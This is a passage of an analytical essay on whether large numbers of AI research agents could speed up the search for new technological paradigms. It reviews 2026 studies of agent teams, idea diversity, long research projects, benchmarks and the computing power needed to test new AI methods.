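The eight workers that did not share needed at most a day to match what the single worker achieved in three, and then they nearly stopped improving. Working separately made them faster, but took them hardly any further. The workers that shared went well past that level. Four of them also reached in 3 hours the score that one worker reached in 24, so they were about eight times as fast with four times the labor. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think that a wider search avoids dead ends in which a single worker gets stuck. But going from four sharing workers to eight added almost nothing after the first few hours. (Each score has a standard error of about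 3.5 points, so small differences mean little.)

No single λ describes these results, since it would have to be above 1 for the first few workers and close to 0 soon afterward. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a different formula to teams of one, two, four and eight. With N workers and t hours, the expected percentile is

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

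and the logarithms are to base 10. By this formula, eight workers need 4.3 hours to reach what one worker reaches in 72. A hundred workers would need 1.3 hours, and ten thousand would need about half an hour. The first seven extra workers make the job about 17 times as fast, while the step from a hundred workers to ten thousand makes it only two and a half times as fast. Nobody has tested the formula on teams anywhere near that large, so these numbers show at most what would happen if the trend continued.

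In *AIRA2*, the larger teams also used more computing power. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) held total spending fixed and changed only how the agents worked. A run cost $40 on one of their four tasks and $20 on the others, and they ran each setup three times. In the first setup, one agent worked in a single long session. In the second, four agents split the budget and could not see each other's work. In the third, four agents could read each other's solutions, and three times during the run they discarded everything except the team's best solution and restarted from it.

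| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team that restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest puzzle, thousands of points (higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Route puzzle, score (higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Program for a simulated chip, clock cycles (lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Training a small language model, error in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

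Each of the four separate agents had only a quarter of the money, but dividing the work this way did not lower the average score on any task. If agents spend at the same rate, the group would also finish in about a quarter of the time.

Progress still slowed in most of the runs without restarts. Over the second half of their budget, the four separate agents improved by only 1.2 percent on the contest puzzle. Agents that could read each other's solutions also stalled. When Tan and colleagues let one such team of four continue on the same puzzle for another 30 proposals per agent, it gained 1.4 percent. When the team restarted from its best solution instead, it gained 9.2 percent at about 60 percent of the cost, although results varied widely across the three repeats.

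The agents seem to have stalled because of their own histories. As an agent's history grew, its edits got smaller. On the chip task, single agents spent two-thirds of their money on turns that produced no new program, nearly always because the agent declared that it could not improve further. One agent said it had reached the practical limit at 1,710 cycles, but the best restarting team got down to 1,077.

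In one run on the chip task, a team had stalled at 1,201 cycles. After a restart, one agent tried a very different way of reading data. Its first version took 1,409 cycles, and its second only matched the starting point. The agent then borrowed a small trick from another agent's program and reached 1,136. Without the restart or the borrowed trick, the new approach might have been abandoned.

Sharing findings can also make results worse. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had groups of four agents write faster GPU programs, using two OpenAI models on four tasks. The agents worked independently in one setup, shared their findings in another, and in a third both shared findings and had different roles, with a leader agent guiding the work. One model failed on one task in every setup, which left seven comparisons. Sharing without roles beat independent work in five, but in the other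 two it produced programs that ran 13 and 31 percent slower. When everyone hears about the same promising result, they may all pursue it. The setup with roles produced the fastest programs in all seven comparisons, between 2 and 28 percent faster than those from independent work. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the runs, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, let the agents organize themselves. Nine agents discussed ideas on a shared forum, criticized proposals before running them, formed teams around the better ones, and kept a list of dead ends. One task was to improve a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. The nine agents needed 34 experiments to reach a level of error that a single agent reached after 65. When both then started from a program that the nine agents had already improved, the nine found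 seven further improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100.

The team did use more labor, since its members produced more text than the single agent while reading, arguing and planning. That is a drawback today, but it would be worthwhile if labor were abundant and experiments scarce. The team's advantage was less clear in extended runs from the original program. It reached about the same error as the single agent sooner, but it finished at 0.9777 after 71 experiments and the single agent at 0.9773 after 83, a difference smaller than the normal variation between runs.

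Adding members did not reliably help. Gao and colleagues tried teams of two, four, nine and fourteen on three tasks:

| Task | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a drug's heart risk (higher is better) | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| Predicting how well a virus protein binds (higher is better) | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |
| Training a small language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |

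The team of fourteen was never the best, and on the protein task the smallest team won easily. These are mostly single runs, and all the teams had a limited number of experiments to share, so a team of fourteen might have done better with more experiments. Still, the results fit Trammell's idea that the available tools limit how many researchers can be useful at once. Here that limit was sometimes below ten.

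Gao and colleagues also measured how much time a team saves by running several experiments at once. With one GPU, an experiment took 9.7 minutes on average, including the time the agents spent thinking. With four GPUs, the average fell to 4.4 minutes, a speed-up of 2.18 instead of 4, because the thinking did not get shorter. Amdahl's formula gives this speed-up if about 72 percent of the original time can be divided among the GPUs. The speed-up could then never exceed about 3.6, however many GPUs the team had. Gao and colleagues think they could reduce the delay by letting each GPU start a new experiment as soon as it is free. The limit therefore describes their present software more than research in general, and better parallelization technology would raise it.

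All these experiments favored large teams in one respect. The agents always had a working program to improve and an automatic score that showed, within minutes or hours, whether a change had helped. They did not have to decide what to work on or what counted as an improvement. If a dozen agents can get in each other's way even under those conditions, thousands will probably be harder to use in a field with no agreed measure of success.

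### Ten thousand agents and one proof

A much larger group of agents has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite. OpenAI published the solution on September 8, 2026. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

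Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. Because they finished in less than four days, the proof cannot have required a chain of sequential reasoning longer than agents could complete in that time. Nobody could have been sure of that beforehand, since mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for decades.

The contribution of the large number of agents is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how long a smaller group would have taken. If λ was 0.3, a hundred agents would have needed about two weeks, so the other 9,900 saved eleven days. If λ was 0.5, a hundred agents would have needed about five weeks, and if it was 0.7, about three months. The published result is compatible with all three estimates.

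Credit for the solution is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and says OpenAI adopted their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, but the company says those prompts could not have influenced its model. Live Science and KDnuggets's *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) report both sides.

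The dispute matters a good deal for the question of successors. If OpenAI's agents came up with the method themselves, they helped find a new approach as well as carry it out. If they started from a method that two people had already found promising, they only carried it out. The public evidence does not settle which account is right.

Progress apparently did not require large numbers of workers. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that a flow can blow up with no outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). The two mathematicians relied heavily on AI, but they knew which approach they wanted to follow and got further than the September result within eleven weeks.

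A mathematical problem like this one is close to ideal for a large workforce. Mathematicians had stated it precisely and agreed that it was worth solving. The agents needed no laboratory or factory, and a computer could check the finished proof, so it didn't need years of testing in use. Failed attempts did no harm as long as one succeeded. In terms of Amdahl's formula, nearly all the time went to work that more agents might speed up.

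Finding a successor to a paradigm is harder to divide among many workers, mainly because nobody can specify the problem as exactly. In the 1940s, an engineer could have asked 10,000 agents for a better vacuum tube and tested their answers, but could not have asked for the transistor's advantages without knowing that the standards for judging devices were about to change. Until researchers know what a successor should be good at, they cannot build the kind of automatic check that made 10,000 agents useful.

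Later in a transition, though, many problems become precisely defined. The builders of the gaseous diffusion plant knew what sort of membrane they needed and could test whether a sample worked. Once such a problem is known, thousands of automated researchers could probably help a great deal, at least where tests are quick and cheap.

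## Whether AI researchers look beyond the approach they start from

Thousands of agents can help develop a new paradigm only after someone has proposed it and tested it fairly. AI systems learn from existing texts, and most research texts are about the approaches in use when they were written. Automated researchers, however many there are, may therefore keep proposing variations on those approaches.

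### How widely AI-generated ideas spread

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compared AI-generated research ideas with human papers. The 219,655 ideas covered 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. For each one, an AI system received five related papers and was asked for a new idea, consisting of a research question and a method. Tang and Yang tested five language models in five setups. In the simplest, the model answered a single prompt. In the other four, it could also search for more papers, and it either criticized its own ideas, checked them in stages, discussed them with other agents or entered them in a tournament.

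Tang and Yang compared the ideas using a program that converts each text into a direction in a high-dimensional space, so that texts with similar content have similar directions. The cosine distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their directions, so it is 0 if the directions are the same and 1 if they are at right angles.

They calculated two measures from these distances. The first is breadth, the average distance between pairs of ideas in the same research area, which they compared with the breadth of an equal number of human papers from that area. The second is how far an idea lies from the average of its five starting papers, which they compared with the distance for later human papers that cite at least one of the five.

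| Source | Breadth | Distance from starting papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 |
| All AI ideas | 0.554 | 0.322 |
| Single prompt | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| Agent Laboratory (agents discuss ideas) | 0.541 | 0.382 |
| GPT-5.4, in all setups | 0.518 | 0.289 |

The AI ideas were 7.5 percent less spread out than the human papers and stayed 21 percent closer to where they started. They stayed closer in all 12 fields that Tang and Yang studied, and were less spread out in all but mathematics.

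Asking for bolder ideas helped with only one of the two measures. The Agent Laboratory setup told its agents to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before", and their ideas went nearly as far from the starting papers as human work did. But those ideas were more alike than the ideas from any other setup, so the agents apparently moved away from the starting papers in similar directions.

Using different models helped a little. Two ideas in the same area from different models were 0.570 apart on average, so mixing models would close at most about a third of the gap in breadth. This suggests that a second AI system would overlook much of what the first one overlooks.

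Tang and Yang also had a language model separate each idea into its question and its methods. About 90 percent of the ideas contained a method absent from the five starting papers, but only 10.5 percent contained a new question. In computer science, physics and engineering, the AI systems almost always kept the existing question.

The gap in breadth is small enough that AI researchers could make up for it by producing more ideas. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve whose spread is also 7.5 percent smaller for AI ideas. The best of about 180 AI ideas would then be as good as the best of 100 human ones. Extra copies are cheap, so the gap would hardly matter. It would matter much more if AI researchers never produced some kinds of idea, and we can't tell from an average distance whether that is so.

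These results may not apply to the leading AI systems, which are far larger than four of the five models tested (8 to 35 billion parameters). The exception, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was narrower than the small models on both measures, so size alone does not explain the gap. Unlike the small models, it produced ideas in areas where human papers get about as many citations as the human follow-on work. But GPT-5.4 is only one model, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones.

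The comparison of distances may also be unfair to the AI systems, which had to start from five papers on one topic. A human paper counts as follow-on work if it cites one of those five, even if it also cites fifty others and mentions that one only for a minor point in a project about something else. Such a paper is far from the starting papers, but the research behind it didn't start from them.

Similarity between texts is also a rough measure of novelty. In the 1940s, a proposal to build an amplifier out of a semiconductor would have shared much of its vocabulary with a proposal for a better vacuum tube. A proposal to use vacuum tubes in an unrelated industry would have looked more distant, although it involved no new principle. Most human papers make progress within a paradigm, so an AI system could match them on both measures and still be unable to find the next one.

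### What agents do over days and weeks

The agents in that study never tested their ideas. An agent that runs experiments finds out when an approach is failing, which might push it toward a different one. Several studies from 2026 followed agents through long projects.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a small language model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The agents had to raise its average score on six kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and logic puzzles. In 104 hours they raised it from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 scored by the developer's own finished version.

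The agents did this by combining known methods. Only the combination and some small changes were their own, such as one that kept the model from getting stuck in repetitive loops. Within the first hour, all four agents had chosen the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main training data. It made up 76 to 87 percent of the public data in each agent's first mixture. The agents looked at 43 of the 447 available datasets, and none of them tested this collection against another dataset under equal conditions.

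After 36 hours, one agent noticed that every model the team had trained used this one collection, and it started a new line of models from other data. The new line scored about 55 when the team's best model was near 62, so the agent dropped it. The team also dropped a second alternative. By the fourth day, all four agents were refining variants of a single model. They had reached a score of 60 on the first day and gained about seven more points over the remaining three days.

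Four agents had been improving the main line for a day and a half, while the alternative got one round of experiments. The test showed which line was better then, but not which had more room to improve. A successor paradigm faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. Zhou, Wang and colleagues consider the lack of different ideas the clearest limit they observed. They add that a team of different models might converge less, and that they ran only one campaign.

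A single agent can stick to one design just as closely. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that spent ten weeks designing an image-recognition network. It tried about a hundred changes, one at a time, and kept each only if it improved the score. On the first set of images, the first successful change produced about 80 percent of the total gain. In a stretch of 29 proposals soon afterward, only six helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points.

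In the later phases, every proposal extended the current best design, and the agent never returned to a branch it had discarded. After a bold proposal failed, the agent made only cautious ones for several turns. Near the end, it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation on its existing design.

Safdar and Saadeldin mostly blame the rule that decides which changes are kept. It discards any change that lowers the score at first, even one that would lead to something better, whoever proposes it. They also point out that the agent behaved differently after they gave it access to research papers and allowed it to rewrite more of the program partway through. The share of proposals that changed the program's code, and not merely its settings, rose from 5 to 76 percent. But part of that increase must come from the new permission,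 and they never ran the same agent under a different rule. Their explanation is plausible and fits the finding that agents often escape a plateau when they restart, but nobody has tested it on this problem.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of work at Amazon, where agents ran more than 220 experiments on two systems that help recommend books. The agents got stuck on both systems, and in each case a change of approach came from outside the agent doing the research.

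In one system, the outsider was a second AI agent, a critic that stepped in only when the previous five rounds had brought little progress. The researcher agent had kept trying new ways to combine the same compressed data. The critic told it that the problem was the data, not the model, and that it should represent each book by the other books customers bought with it. Over the next three rounds, the share of cases in which a customer's next purchase was among six recommendations rose from 5.48 to 5.98 percent. Further work on the same basis raised it to 6.90 percent, compared with 3.79 percent for the best result by hand.

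The other system got its new directions from people. The agent had raised the main score from 0.348 to 0.691 by itself. People then told it to use only the content of the books, and the score fell to 0.633. When they told it to combine content with customer behavior, the score rose to 0.735.

Chandran and colleagues conclude that an agent optimizes well within a paradigm but needs outside help to move to a new one. Their "paradigms" are far smaller than Dosi's, since choosing different input data would count as normal progress under his definition. The critic in their study was also a language model, from the same developer as the researcher agent. If one model cannot leave a failing approach but another can suggest where to move, then language models have the ability to change approach, and the problem is how people organize the work.

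Two other observations from Amazon give conflicting evidence. One agent noticed that the system ignored about 83 percent of the catalog, because no customer had yet bought those books together with others. It devised a way to include them, although nobody had asked it to and doing so did not raise the score. But no agent questioned whether the score measured the right thing, even when the best-scoring solutions were useless in practice. This is a serious gap, because a change of paradigm often involves new standards for what counts as better.

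All these agents had a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without one. Kirgis and colleagues obtained the central research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

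The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas quickly, on small or artificial datasets, and gave up on them when the results were weak. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then decided to write a paper arguing that no approach of this kind would work. It never changed course, though it had 110 hours left. An AI reviewer that the agents consulted rejected every draft, and they responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

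Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. But they tested only two questions. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever happened, which may have encouraged them to settle for a modest negative result. Both models have stronger successors.

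Giving up early can make a parallel search much less likely to succeed. In the earlier example of a hundred teams, each with a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one success falls from 63 to 18 percent if teams abandon four out of five approaches that would have worked. Five times as many teams would make up the loss, provided that different teams give up on different approaches. But if the good approach looks unpromising in every small test, all the copies will abandon it for the same reason.

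### A large search within one family of designs

Some AI systems do examine huge numbers of candidates. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe ASI-Arch, which ran 1,773 experiments on new designs for language models. They report 105 designs that beat the best human ones in their tests. (The first version of the paper, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, counted 106.)

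All of these designs belong to the linear attention family. In a standard transformer, a mechanism called attention compares every word of a text with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention replaces the full comparison with a running summary, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, an existing linear attention design, and usually built each new candidate from one of the ten best so far. It stopped any candidate that took more than twice as long to train as DeltaNet.

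ASI-Arch also drew heavily on human work. Xu and colleagues gave it lessons from about 100 papers on linear attention. They then had a language model trace the ideas in its designs, and the model attributed 51.7 percent of them to this literature, or 48.6 percent among the 105 best designs. On average over 14 tests, the best of the largest models ASI-Arch tested beat DeltaNet by 0.97 percentage points, while Mamba2, a strong human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34.

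Whether ASI-Arch was working on a successor to standard attention depends on where one draws the boundary. Linear attention is a possible replacement, but people had already found it, and ASI-Arch was helping to develop it. It did this quickly, and the number of successful designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments. But its creators had chosen the family of designs, the starting point and the tests, so the search could not show whether AI would have picked linear attention on its own.

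### What benchmarks reward

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether research agents do better when they search more widely. They ran six agents, all based on GPT-5.4, on 18 machine-learning tasks. Each task came with an established method to improve, and each agent could test 100 modifications. Each agent attempted every task three times, for a total of 324 runs.

The simplest and the most elaborate of the six agents did best, with almost identical average improvements of 0.192 and 0.193. The simplest ran a basic autoresearch loop and kept only changes that improved the result, while the most elaborate kept a tree of partial solutions and returned to promising branches.

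Zou and colleagues also converted the program at each step into a point in a many-dimensional space, much as Tang and Yang did with texts. The number of distinct groups of solutions an agent tried had practically no correlation with its final result (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). In these tasks, agents did slightly better when they moved farther from the original method (a correlation of 0.12) and slightly worse when they scattered their attempts in many directions.

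The simplest agent ranked first on tasks where many small changes helped, but sixth out of seven on tasks where improvements were rare. Zou and colleagues also built a new agent, which made small changes until it stopped improving and then explored several branches at once. It had the highest average of the seven, 0.208. Fields that need a successor are presumably more like the tasks where improvements are rare, so the benchmark gives some support to searching widely after progress has stalled.

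This kind of benchmark could hardly reward a new paradigm, though. Each test run had to finish within 40 minutes, which kept experiments small. The agents could edit only certain files, and the benchmark scored results by the measure the field already used. Zou and colleagues also gave a score of zero to any result worse than the original method's. An agent that spent all 100 steps on a new approach and nearly matched the old one would therefore score the same as an agent that did nothing.

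To allow for this, benchmark designers could give agents months instead of days, measure how fast a new approach is improving as well as how good it is, and keep some tests at larger scale. These changes would make a benchmark slower and more expensive, and someone would still have to decide in advance which kinds of failure count as promising. Meanwhile, developers who train or select agents on existing benchmarks may be favoring habits that keep agents close to the prevailing approach.

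### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

AI systems have already reached mathematical results that contradicted long-standing expectations. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, for points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026).

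By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that if a map moves the points of a space according to polynomial formulas, and its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume, has the same nonzero value everywhere, then another polynomial map can reverse it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to check and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

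These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI systems can only repeat what a field believes. A system that followed expert opinion would have kept trying to prove the Erdős conjecture. Tao's remark also suggests that the Jacobian result did not come from a large number of attempts alone.

Both cases fit Tang and Yang's findings quite well, however. In each, people had asked the question decades earlier, and AI found an unexpected way to answer it. Tang and Yang's AI systems often proposed new methods but seldom new questions, and mathematics was the only field where their ideas were no less varied than those in human papers. The ability to find surprising answers is valuable in itself, because many successor technologies are also new answers to old questions. The transistor, for example, did a job that vacuum tubes already did.

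As with the Navier–Stokes problem, the difference is how soon anyone can recognize success. A new technology may be worse than the old one for years, and during that time its supporters can't prove that it will ever be better. The agents in the long projects did badly in this situation, when a reasonable idea produced a disappointing first result.

### Human narrowness and artificial diversity

People search narrowly too. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, start from the observation that researchers in established fields tend to explore only a limited part of the possible designs. Kuhn thought that a paradigm has this effect on everyone who works within it, and scientists also crowd into popular topics. Tang and Yang's figure for human breadth comes from the papers of many separate groups, so a single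 laboratory would probably look much narrower.

Automated researchers could therefore help even if they search no more broadly than people do, as long as they look in places that people neglect. Tang and Yang's data provide little evidence on whether they do. In their study, AI ideas covered 28.5 percent of the most common keywords in the next year's papers, compared with 36.5 percent for human follow-on work. But this measures how well ideas match the topics people studied next, so an AI system would get no credit for finding a successor that people neglected.

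Trammell argues that AI teams could eventually become more diverse than human ones. He accepts that they are much less diverse today and calls this a severe limitation. A hundred copies of Einstein, he writes, might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But neural networks are far easier to alter than brains. Developers could train copies of a system on different material, or let each keep learning from its own experience, until the copies think in different ways.

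Liu and colleagues tried a much simpler version of this. They gave each of sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra a written profile from a different scientific discipline. One profile described how engineers filter noisy signals, and another how small disturbances grow or fade in a system that changes over time. The copies took turns proposing new designs for linear attention, kept private notes and shared their results. In 80 rounds they found a design that outperformed their starting point in every category of test, including when Liu and colleagues trained it at almost nine times the original size.

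When Liu and colleagues removed the profiles, the copies explored fewer mechanisms and stopped making progress early. Removing the agents' private notes also made the search worse. A written profile is about the easiest way to make copies differ, and it had a clear effect on a strong current model, which supports Trammell's view. But the search stayed within linear attention, because Liu and colleagues had set that as the task and rejected any design that took 20 percent longer to train than the original. Agents with sixteen different backgrounds found more ways to improve a given approach, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether they would also find more alternatives to it.

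A copy that thinks differently from the best available researcher may also be a worse researcher. Few laboratories would trade quality for diversity when labor is scarce. With very abundant labor, they could tolerate most of their copies being wrong, so long as the copies made different mistakes. Trammell's argument is therefore stronger in the future he describes than for a laboratory with a handful of agents.

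### A limit of current agents or a lasting one

Several explanations fit the evidence, and they lead to different predictions. The models may be unable to produce ideas far from what they have read. They may be capable of it but work under rules and instructions that discourage it. Or the difficulty may lie in the research problem itself, in which case better agents would face it too.

If the problem lies in the models and is temporary, newer models should do better under the same conditions. Researchers could repeat Tang and Yang's test with each new generation to see whether the gap closes. GPT-5.4's narrow results suggest that it may not close by itself. Companies train models to give the answer that most people would judge best, which could make copies more alike as they become more capable.

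If the problem is how the work is organized, reorganizing it should help even with the same model. The critic at Amazon, the disciplinary profiles and the agent that broadened its search after stalling already provide some evidence for this. A more direct test would be to repeat the *Athanor* experiment but forbid each agent to start from a dataset that another had chosen, and to give every line of research the same amount of work before comparing scores. If the agents then found a better line than the one they had all preferred, their early agreement was a mistake that a simple rule could correct. If every alternative still lost, their first choice was probably sound and the lack of variety did little harm.

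Another test would be to train a model only on texts from before a known transition, then ask many copies what should replace the technology of that time. For language models, the texts might end in 2016, the year before researchers introduced the transformer. Developers should count how many copies propose something like the real successor and how many keep working on it after a poor first result. A model trained on less text would be weaker than today's best, so failure would prove little, but success would be strong evidence that copies can find a new paradigm.

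The explanation that would still hold for better agents is that a fair trial of a new approach is expensive. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and nobody can tell from a small test whether it will overtake it. The agent in *Athanor* reasonably dropped an approach that was seven points behind when it had less than three days left and a limited number of GPUs. A human team would probably have done the same. More imaginative agents would propose more approaches that face the same constraints. Cheap labor could let researchers pursue each one for longer, but only where the trials are also cheap to run.

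## Testing a new AI method: computing power and scale

Abundant researchers are most likely to shorten transitions in AI software, because a new way to train a language model is a program that a company can adopt on the chips it already owns, with no new factory or endurance test. Without the five years for tooling, financing and qualifying, the twelve-year transition in the earlier table would take seven years. If search then became 100 times faster and development 4 times faster, those seven years would shrink to about one. That is a speed-up of 6.8 times, compared with 2 times when the five years are included.

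Whether development can speed up that much depends on experiment compute, the computing power available for testing new AI methods. Researchers can't yet predict from a method's description how well it will perform, so they have to train one model with it and another with the old method, using the same amount of computing power, and compare the two. New chips take a long time to arrive, so in the short run a company has to share out roughly the chips it has.

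### What a fair comparison takes

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured how much computing power the main improvements to language models since 2012 have saved. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern model and checked how much more computing power it needed to reach the same quality. Most improvements saved less than half of the computing power.

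Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold saving over the older design, whereas multiplying their individual savings would give 21.7-fold. A laboratory that tests each idea separately will therefore overestimate the ideas' combined effect, and it cannot test every combination.

A new method also needs settings that suit it. Researchers long believed that SGD, a simple procedure for adjusting a network during training, was inherently worse for transformers than a newer procedure called Adam. Later work cited by Gundlach and colleagues found only a very small gap once the settings were right. They add that the field took many years to learn how best to scale transformers, and that other designs might need a similar effort. A new method can therefore do worse in its first comparison just because people have spent years tuning the old one. Automated researchers could do this tuning patiently,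 but each setting they try requires another training run.

### Gains that grow with scale

Companies save money by testing new methods on small models, which works well when a method helps equally at every size. The transformer did not. Before 2017, the standard design for language models was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at several small sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), then extended the trends to the training budgets of leading models.

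| Where they made the comparison | Transformer's advantage over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Small models, modest quality | 7.9 times |
| Small models, better quality | 29 times |
| Training budgets of 2017 (extrapolated) | about 77 times |
| Training budgets of 2023 (extrapolated) | 352 times |

An advantage of 29 means the transformer reaches the same quality with 1/29 of the computing power. The figure for 2023 covers only the switch to an early transformer, not later refinements, so it understates the full difference.

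The advantage grows because the two designs improve at different rates. As computing power C increases, a model's error falls toward a floor that no design can get below. If the remaining error falls in proportion to C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, the new design's advantage is

advantage = k × C^(1 − a/b)

where k is a constant. When a and b are equal, the exponent is zero and the advantage is the same at every scale. When b is larger, the advantage keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues find that the transformer's advantage rises by about 63 percent a year if training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, which implies an exponent of about 0.35. Ten times the computing power then makes the advantage 2.2 times as large.

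A method that improves faster with scale can start out behind. Suppose a successor is only half as efficient as the old approach in a small test, where almost anyone would reject it. If its relative efficiency grows as scale to the power of 0.35, it catches up at about seven times the scale of the test and is 63 times as efficient at a million times the scale. With an exponent of 0.1, it catches up only at about a thousand times the scale and is twice as efficient at a million. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility and conclude that limited computing power can prevent researchers from discovering an improvement as well as from using it.

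A careful laboratory would run small tests at several sizes and estimate the slope of relative efficiency against scale, as Gundlach and colleagues did. This takes much less computing power than one large trial and would catch many successors that a single small test would miss. But small errors in the slope become large errors in the forecast. If the exponent of 0.35 could be a quarter higher or lower, the successor's efficiency at a million times the scale could be anywhere from 19 to 211 times that of the old approach. A company would still have to run larger trials before using the successor for its main model.

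The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation far beyond the experiments, and better settings for the LSTM might reduce it. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the transformer's advantage at only about sevenfold, equal to 20 percent of all gains from better algorithms over nine years, or nearly two years of progress. They used a single multiplier for all sizes and warned that it might be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more computing power. On a logarithmic scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the gains they could account for to the transformer. If they are right, one change of design contributed more than all the small refinements together, and finding the next such change early would be very valuable.

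The transformer would also have been less useful the earlier it was invented. If the same trend held in the years before 2017, a transformer invented in 2012 would have had an advantage of about 7x at the training budgets of that time, compared with 77x in 2017. A very large group of researchers in 2012 might have found it and seen a useful improvement, but most of the benefit would have come only with more computing power.

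### Dividing a fixed budget

The number of large trials depends on the budget, not on how many researchers have ideas. A hypothetical company might reserve 100,000 GPUs for experiments for a year and divide the GPU time equally among three sizes of trial.

| Size of trial | GPUs | Days | Trials in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 | 1 | 1,520,000 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 10 | 1,217 |
| Large | 20,000 | 30 | 20 |

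A thousand people who each set up two small trials a week would run about 100,000 a year and leave most of the small-trial budget unused. Automated researchers could use all of it. But the company runs 20 large trials whether ten people or ten million automated researchers propose the candidates. Even with the entire budget spent on large trials, it could run only 60.

If each candidate has a 1 percent chance of working, 20 large trials produce at least one success 18 percent of the time. More researchers can't raise the number of large trials, but they might raise each one's chance of success by choosing better candidates. How much depends on what they can learn from small trials. In the next table, small trials are used to screen a long list of candidates, and in every case 10 percent of the candidates that would fail a large trial pass the screening.

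| Share of good candidates that pass the small trials | Chance that each large trial succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.3% | 82% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 18% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 4% |

When small trials are reliable, screening raises the company's odds of finding a successor from poor to good, and a workforce that can screen a million candidates is extremely useful. When good candidates pass no more often than bad ones, screening doesn't help. When a successor tends to look worse at small scale, as in the bottom row, the company would do better to pick its 20 candidates at random, and a larger workforce would only apply the misleading test to more candidates.

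The first row probably describes most improvements to an existing approach. Gundlach and colleagues found two exceptions, the transformer and a change in how developers divide a budget between a larger model and more training data. Each of the other improvements they tested helped about equally at every size they tried. A company that has learned to trust its small trials may therefore have learned this from improvements to existing approaches, which are the wrong cases for judging a new method.

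### Whether labor can replace computing power

Besides making better choices, researchers can make up for scarce computing power by catching bugs before a run starts, designing experiments that answer several questions at once, and stopping failing runs early. If the company above could stop three-quarters of its large trials after a quarter of the time, the same budget would be enough for 46 of them instead of 20. However, it might also stop a successor that improves slowly at first.

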